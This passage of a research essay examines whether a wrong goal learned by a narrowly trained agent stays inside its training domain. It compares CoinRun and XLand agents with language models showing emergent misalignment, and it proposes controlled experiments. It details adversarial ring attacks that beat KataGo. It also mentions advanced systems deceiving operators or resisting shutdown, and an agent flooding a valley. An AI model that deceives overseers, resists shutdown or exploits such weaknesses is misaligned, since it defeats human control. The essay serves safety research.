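| Most or least frequent step | 59 to 78 |
| First or last step | 28 to 39 |
| Majority or minority step | About 0 |

Almost all of the network's answers remained valid, so this was not a general breakdown. A narrow change can therefore spread widely in a network that was never trained on text about villains.

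Two observations favour the by-product explanation for this network. The change spread most to tasks that involve similar operations, such as counting or finding a position, and hardly at all to some others. The variant also seems to have been chosen at random for each pretraining example. If so, the data contained no consistent author who preferred variant 2 everywhere, and pretraining would not have led the network to learn one.

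Language models show a milder version of the same pattern. Askin and colleagues fine-tuned several models on bad answers to four kinds of task, such as giving advice or summarizing a text, in medicine, finance and sport. The misalignment transferred more strongly to the same task in another subject than to another task in the same subject. A persona that is equally bad at everything would not produce this difference, though a persona might be more apparent in advice than in summaries.

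The experiment with the artificial language is limited evidence about real models. Switching between two equally good answers is a much smaller change than starting to recommend crimes. The network also learned only from example answers, not from reward, so it is not directly comparable to the agents in games.

Askin and colleagues did vary the pretraining, however, by changing the share of variant 2 from 32.5 to 100 percent. On the easiest task, variant 2 made up 15 to 18 percent of answers outside the training combination, whatever its share in pretraining. On the hardest task, that figure rose from about 7 to 15 percent. Earlier exposure to the unwanted answers can therefore make a narrow change spread further, at least when the network has not learned the task well.

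These comparisons always included variant 2 in pretraining, so they don't show what would happen if it first appeared during the narrow fine-tuning. They also don't test the persona explanation directly. Researchers could do that with the same artificial language by pretraining one network on text divided among invented authors, some of whom always give variant 2 whatever the task, and another on text that mixes the variants at random. If the effects of the narrow training spread much further in the first network, pretraining on consistent characters would be the cause.

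## Does the failure stay inside the training domain?

A wrong goal can extend beyond the training domain in the situations where it shows, the kinds of behaviour it affects, or the consequences of that behaviour, and each needs a separate answer. A language model fine-tuned on insecure code may recommend crimes when asked about an unrelated subject. A CoinRun agent does nothing comparable, which suggests that a wrong goal extends less far in an agent trained from scratch. But an agent that can do very little may still cause harm in situations very unlike its training.

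### The situations in which the wrong goal shows

For the wrong goal to show, the proxy must call for different behaviour from the reward, and the agent's skills must still work. If K is the set of situations in which the agent stays skilled, and D is the set in which the two goals come apart, the failure can occur anywhere in

$$K \cap D.$$

In CoinRun, D contains the levels where the coin is off the agent's usual path. K contains a huge number of levels the agent never saw in training, but not levels with altered contrast, where its skills break down.

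The failure therefore extends beyond the training data, as far as the agent's skills do, and better skills extend it further. Training on 100,000 levels made K much larger without giving the agent any experience of D.

### The argument for a bound on behaviour

Some writers on AI safety favour narrow systems for their limited scope. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that advanced AI could take the form of many services, each with a bounded task, instead of one general agent. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre sees the main danger in systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, and recommends building powerful tools that lack this combination. Neither was writing about game agents, but the CoinRun agent is about as narrow as a learning system can be, which makes it a good test of what narrowness achieves.

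The CoinRun agent receives a small picture and responds with one of 15 game actions. Its training gave it no reason to represent people, human oversight or any other task. Bad fine-tuning can strengthen a persona that a language model already has, but the CoinRun network has no persona. Its wrong goal can depend only on what the network learned about platforms, enemies and walls.

This does rule out some serious failures. Langosco and colleagues warn that a highly advanced system with the wrong goal might deceive its operators or prevent them from shutting it down. To do either, the system would need some information about its operators and some way to affect them, and CoinRun provides neither.

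However, the fact that a CoinRun agent never misbehaves on other subjects is not evidence that its wrong goal is narrow. With only 15 actions, it has no way to misbehave on them, whatever it learned in training. A badly misaligned language model limited to the same 15 actions couldn't praise a dictator either.

### What the published tests measured

Researchers have hardly tested the claim about what the agent has learned. Langosco and colleagues changed the layout or the objects within one game, and Shah and colleagues changed the length of an episode or the agent's partner within one environment. The 276 pairs of objects in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* all appear in the same kind of maze. None of these tests gave a trained agent a different task and looked for traces of the wrong goal it had learned.

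Procgen would make a first test easy. All its games share the same picture size and actions, so a network trained on CoinRun can play any of the others without modification. A researcher could put the network in the maze game and count how often it tries to move right. They would need to compare that count with the count for agents trained on randomly placed coins. Those agents also spend much of their time running right, so only a difference between the two groups could be an effect of the wrong goal.

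Both groups would most likely get stuck, because agents learn nothing about mazes from CoinRun. In a sense, this would confine the failure to the training domain, but only because the agent's skills don't carry over. It would provide little reassurance about an agent whose skills do.

### Superhuman Go programs

KataGo is a narrow system that learned the board game Go mainly by playing against itself, and it plays much better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program to beat it. The adversary could make only legal moves, but it could predict KataGo's replies by querying its network. Training the strongest adversary took about 14 percent as much computing as training KataGo.

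This adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo can search ahead before each move, and the steps in that search are called visits. At 4,096 visits, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, KataGo lost 97.3 percent of 1,000 games. At 10 million visits, it still lost 72 percent of 50 games. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs. A Go expert on the research team learned the strategy from the game records and used it to win more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

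KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08 percent of its training games from ring positions. A later network won all 50 games against the original adversary with only 32 visits. But after further training, the adversary won 47 percent of games against that network at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence after KataGo had received more than twice as much of the same training. They also tried two others. One alternated nine rounds of attack and defence, and the other replaced KataGo's type of image-processing network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. New ring attacks beat all three:

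| Go program | Visits per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo in May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo in May 2024, with more of this training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

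These figures show that a defence against one form of the attack may not work against another, even when the rings differ in ways a human would consider minor. They don't measure how often KataGo fails in ordinary play, because the adversaries were trained to find its weaknesses.

KataGo appears to be trying to win these games but misjudging the position, although a highly skilled program playing confidently as it heads for defeat could look like a case of goal misgeneralization. For most of a lost game, it typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 percent. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before the adversary captures the ring. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the networks fail to represent ring shapes, which amateur players easily learn to recognize.

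The effect of search also suggests that KataGo loses because of mistaken judgement rather than because it is pursuing something other than winning. KataGo looks for moves that lead to positions its network rates as likely wins, and it loses less often when it searches more. If it were pursuing another goal, more search should instead help it achieve that goal.

Shah and colleagues' definition also rules out goal misgeneralization here, because it requires the behaviour to fit some other goal, and there is no plausible goal that KataGo achieves by losing a ring of its own stones. KataGo might still pass their loose test of capability for any one form of the ring attack, since a small amount of training was enough to stop the original adversary.

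An earlier attack by Wang, Gleave and colleagues is harder to classify. The adversary left scattered stones in areas that KataGo had surrounded, and KataGo passed as if these stones no longer counted. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game. The stones did count under the computer rules in force, and KataGo lost 99.9 percent of games when it played without search. KataGo may have been trying to win under a different scoring rule, or it may simply have misjudged the score, and both explanations fit the result equally well.

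KataGo can only place a stone or pass, so its failure can't go beyond losing a game of Go. Other Go programs share the weakness. Without further training, the adversary that had learned to beat KataGo won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. These programs all perform the same task, so the results provide no evidence that a fault in one task spreads to another.

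### Narrow behaviour with wide consequences

Wang, Gleave and colleagues warn that similar failures in automated trading or self-driving vehicles could be disastrous. A trading program may have no more kinds of output than KataGo, but its outputs move money. A failure's consequences depend on what the system's actions affect, so a system can cause harm without any broad tendency to do so.

A wrong goal can carry over to situations outside the training domain. For example, an agent might be trained from scratch in a simulator to control a reservoir's gate, using readings from a few gauges to decide how far to open it. The reward is correct. The agent gains points for each day the town has enough water and loses many points if the valley floods. But the simulated years contain no extreme rain, so a fuller reservoir is always better, and the agent learns to keep it as full as possible. In an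 exceptionally wet year, it would skilfully hold back water until the reservoir overflowed.

This agent would have even fewer choices than the CoinRun agent and would have no information about the people in the valley. No one could test its behaviour on other subjects, but its wrong goal could still lead it to flood those people's homes. The harm can also be permanent, as in Tree Gridworld when the felled trees could not grow back.

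A defender of narrow systems could reply that such an agent is easier to control than a general one. Engineers could install a rule that opens the gate when the water reaches a certain height, whatever the agent chooses. It is much harder to write a rule that covers everything a language model might say.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the first adversary then lost all 1,000 games. But when they trained another adversary against the protected version, it discovered the ring attack. The rule had fixed only the problem they knew about. In the reservoir, the designers would have to think of floods before they could write such a rule, and they could then have put floods in the simulator instead.

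### When training covers a whole family of worlds

Training on only one game limits how far a failure can spread, but this limit weakens as training covers more games. The most ambitious examples use XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world from DeepMind. A program generates its terrain, objects, other players and goals. The agent has a first-person view and receives a coded description of its goal, such as putting a black pyramid near a yellow sphere.

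*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes five generations of agents trained in XLand with reinforcement learning. After the first, each generation began by partly imitating the best agent of the previous one. The final agent earned at least some reward in every test task that was possible for a human.

These agents pursue the goal they are given, unlike an agent that always heads for the corner of a maze. In 500 simple tasks, the researchers changed the goal partway through an episode, which had never happened in training. The agent did almost as well as when its memory was reset at the moment of the change. A wrong goal in such an agent would more likely be a tendency that affects how it pursues any goal it is given than a fixed target.

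Some evidence suggests that such tendencies exist. The researchers designed a game in which an agent could use either of two spheres, but its opponent needed one of them. Both spheres were equally far from where the agent had to take them, so the only reason to prefer one was to avoid a conflict. Agents saved later in training avoided conflict more often, although this did not necessarily earn them more reward. They had never trained against the opponents in the test, so they must have acquired the tendency in other tasks.

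The result is evidence that an agent trained from scratch on many tasks can carry a disposition, in this case avoiding conflict, into a new task. But avoiding conflict is not obviously a wrong goal. It may have increased reward elsewhere in training, and agents that did not avoid conflict received less reward when they met more experienced opponents.

The training worlds never contained a place from which the agent could not escape. In a different test, the researchers built a world with a deep chasm, and the agents fell in and stayed there. The paper suggests that the agents assume they cannot get trapped. This seems closer to a capability failure than to a wrong goal, because the agents gained nothing by falling in. But it shows that every world in a very large training set can lack the same feature.

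Broad training should therefore produce fewer wrong goals of the CoinRun kind, because a feature that the generator varies, such as an object's position, stops being a reliable proxy. But any wrong goals that remain could affect many tasks at once, because an agent can come to rely on a feature that is the same in every generated world.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes AdA, an agent trained in a still larger family of worlds, a version of XLand with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Some tasks have hidden rules, such as two objects vanishing when they come close together. AdA discovers the rules by trial and error and adapts within minutes, about as fast as trained human players, without updating its weights.

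Unlike the CoinRun agent, AdA receives its most recent reward as an input, so it could in principle detect when a proxy stops producing reward. That may not be enough, since the cultural transmission agent could also observe its reward and still followed the anti-expert.

Even AdA acts through one fixed interface. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey that traces the methods behind AdA, notes that AdA's observations must be the same size in every task.

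AdA can attempt an enormous number of tasks, but only ones that XLand can present, so its range of behaviour is far smaller than a language model's.

In *Kinetix*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) built a similar family of tasks in two dimensions. Their generator combines circles, polygons, joints and thrusters into tens of millions of physics puzzles, some of which resemble walking robots or pinball. In every puzzle, the agent gets a point for making a green shape touch a blue one and loses a point if the green shape touches a red one. After 5 billion training steps, an agent was tested on hand-made levels it had never seen. It could solve most of the small levels and some of the medium ones, but progress on the large ones was slow.

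Kinetix also shows how broad training might overlook a wrong goal. Most random levels are either trivial or impossible, so Matthews and colleagues select levels by their learnability,

$$p(1-p),$$

where p is the agent's success rate on the level. Learnability is 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time and zero when it never succeeds. This removes impossible levels, but it would also remove a solvable level that the agent always fails because it is pursuing the wrong goal. With a success rate of 2 percent, the level would score about 0.02 and would probably lose its place to others. XLand's selection has a similar weakness, since it rejects tasks in which the agent does not reliably beat a player that acts at random. This is a possible problem, not one that either team reports, but it means that a generator's full variety may never reach the agent.

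### What later training can carry over

Researchers increasingly use broadly trained agents as a starting point for learning something else. In XLand, 100 million further steps on a single hand-made task, about 30 minutes of training, raised the average score from 39 to 77 percent of a generous upper limit. Agents trained from random weights for the same number of steps reached 9 percent. Matthews and colleagues found that fine-tuning their general agent worked much better than training from scratch, and the fine-tuned agent solved some levels on which ordinary training made no progress. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) trains an agent on goals it sets for itself, partly so that it can serve as a starting point for longer fine-tuning.

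Extra training can also widen an agent's range of behaviour. In one XLand task, the agent had to lead another player, which was programmed to follow it, onto a particular floor. The original agent never managed this, but after 30 minutes of fine-tuning it did so consistently. An agent trained from scratch can therefore learn to influence others when its environment contains them and it is rewarded for doing so.

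If skills carry over into later tasks, wrong goals might too. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* found that preferences learned in a first stage of training survived a second stage, but both stages took place in the same maze game.

XLand provides a small piece of evidence that agents do not always keep an early objective. The first two generations of agents were rewarded for achieving a goal, then for undoing it, then for achieving it again, which taught them to explore. Later generations learned partly by imitating their predecessors, but they were rewarded for keeping the goal achieved. In one example from the final generation, the agent spent most of a minute rearranging three cubes, found the required layout and then left them alone.

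The two results may differ because of what the later training penalized. An XLand agent that kept undoing its goal would have lost reward, but a maze agent lost none by keeping a preference for objects that no longer appeared. If this is right, an early wrong goal is most likely to survive when it doesn't lower reward on the new task, and nobody would notice it in that case.

### An experiment to decide the matter

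None of these results shows whether a wrong goal spreads less in an agent trained from scratch than in a pretrained one. The direct test would be to train both agents on the same ambiguous task and then evaluate them on unrelated tasks. A physics environment like Kinetix would suit this well because its code is public, it contains many kinds of task, and it supports other reward functions.

The experiment would start with two copies of the same network. One would first train on a wide range of physics tasks, while the other kept its random initial weights. Both would then train to the same score on bringing a green shape to a blue one that is always at the right-hand edge. The broad training should contain no blue shapes and should involve movement to the left as often as to the right, so that it doesn't favor either reaching the blue shape or moving right in advance.

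Testing the agents on levels with the blue shape elsewhere would then show whether they had learned to move right instead of seeking the blue shape. If only one had, that would show that pretraining affects which goal an agent learns, but comparing how far the wrong goal spreads would require both agents to have learned it.

An agent trained only on the narrow task would be unable to balance a pole or throw a ball, so its failures on these unrelated tasks would not be evidence about its goals. Both agents would need some practice on the new tasks first. Each new task could have two equally good solutions, one on the left and one on the right, so that this practice neither rewards nor penalizes the old proxy.

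Let m be the share of episodes in which an agent chooses the solution on the right. A control group would go through exactly the same training, except that the blue shape in the narrow task would appear in random places. The spread of the wrong goal is then

$$\Delta = m_{\text{ambiguous}} - m_{\text{control}},$$

and the contribution of pretraining is

$$\Delta_{\text{pretrained}} - \Delta_{\text{scratch}}.$$

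Suppose, with invented numbers, that pretrained agents choose the right-hand solution 70 percent of the time after ambiguous training and 50 percent of the time in the control group. For agents trained from scratch, the figures are 53 and 50 percent. Ambiguous training would then have raised the rate by 20 percentage points in the pretrained agents and by 3 in the others, so pretraining would account for 17 points of the wrong goal's spread. Each group would need many agents, because nothing in the new tasks favours either side and an individual agent's choice could depend heavily on its random seed.

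Another pair of groups could receive reward for moving right and ignoring the blue shape. This would separate the effect of pretraining from the effect of rewarding bad behaviour. The comparison between CoinRun and emergent misalignment mixes these two effects.

The same experiment would be much harder with text. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues suggest that a model's initial behaviour may matter more in reinforcement learning than in fine-tuning on example answers. A language model with random weights produces meaningless strings, so a grader would almost never find an answer to reward. Researchers can avoid this problem by using a physics world, but they can't test for personas there, because nothing in it has a character.

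If the wrong goal spread only in the pretrained agents, then pretraining would be what allows a narrow failure to become broad, and failures in agents trained from scratch would really be confined to the training domain. If it spread equally in both, the failure in CoinRun would seem confined mainly because the agent has only 15 actions and no other task to be tested on.
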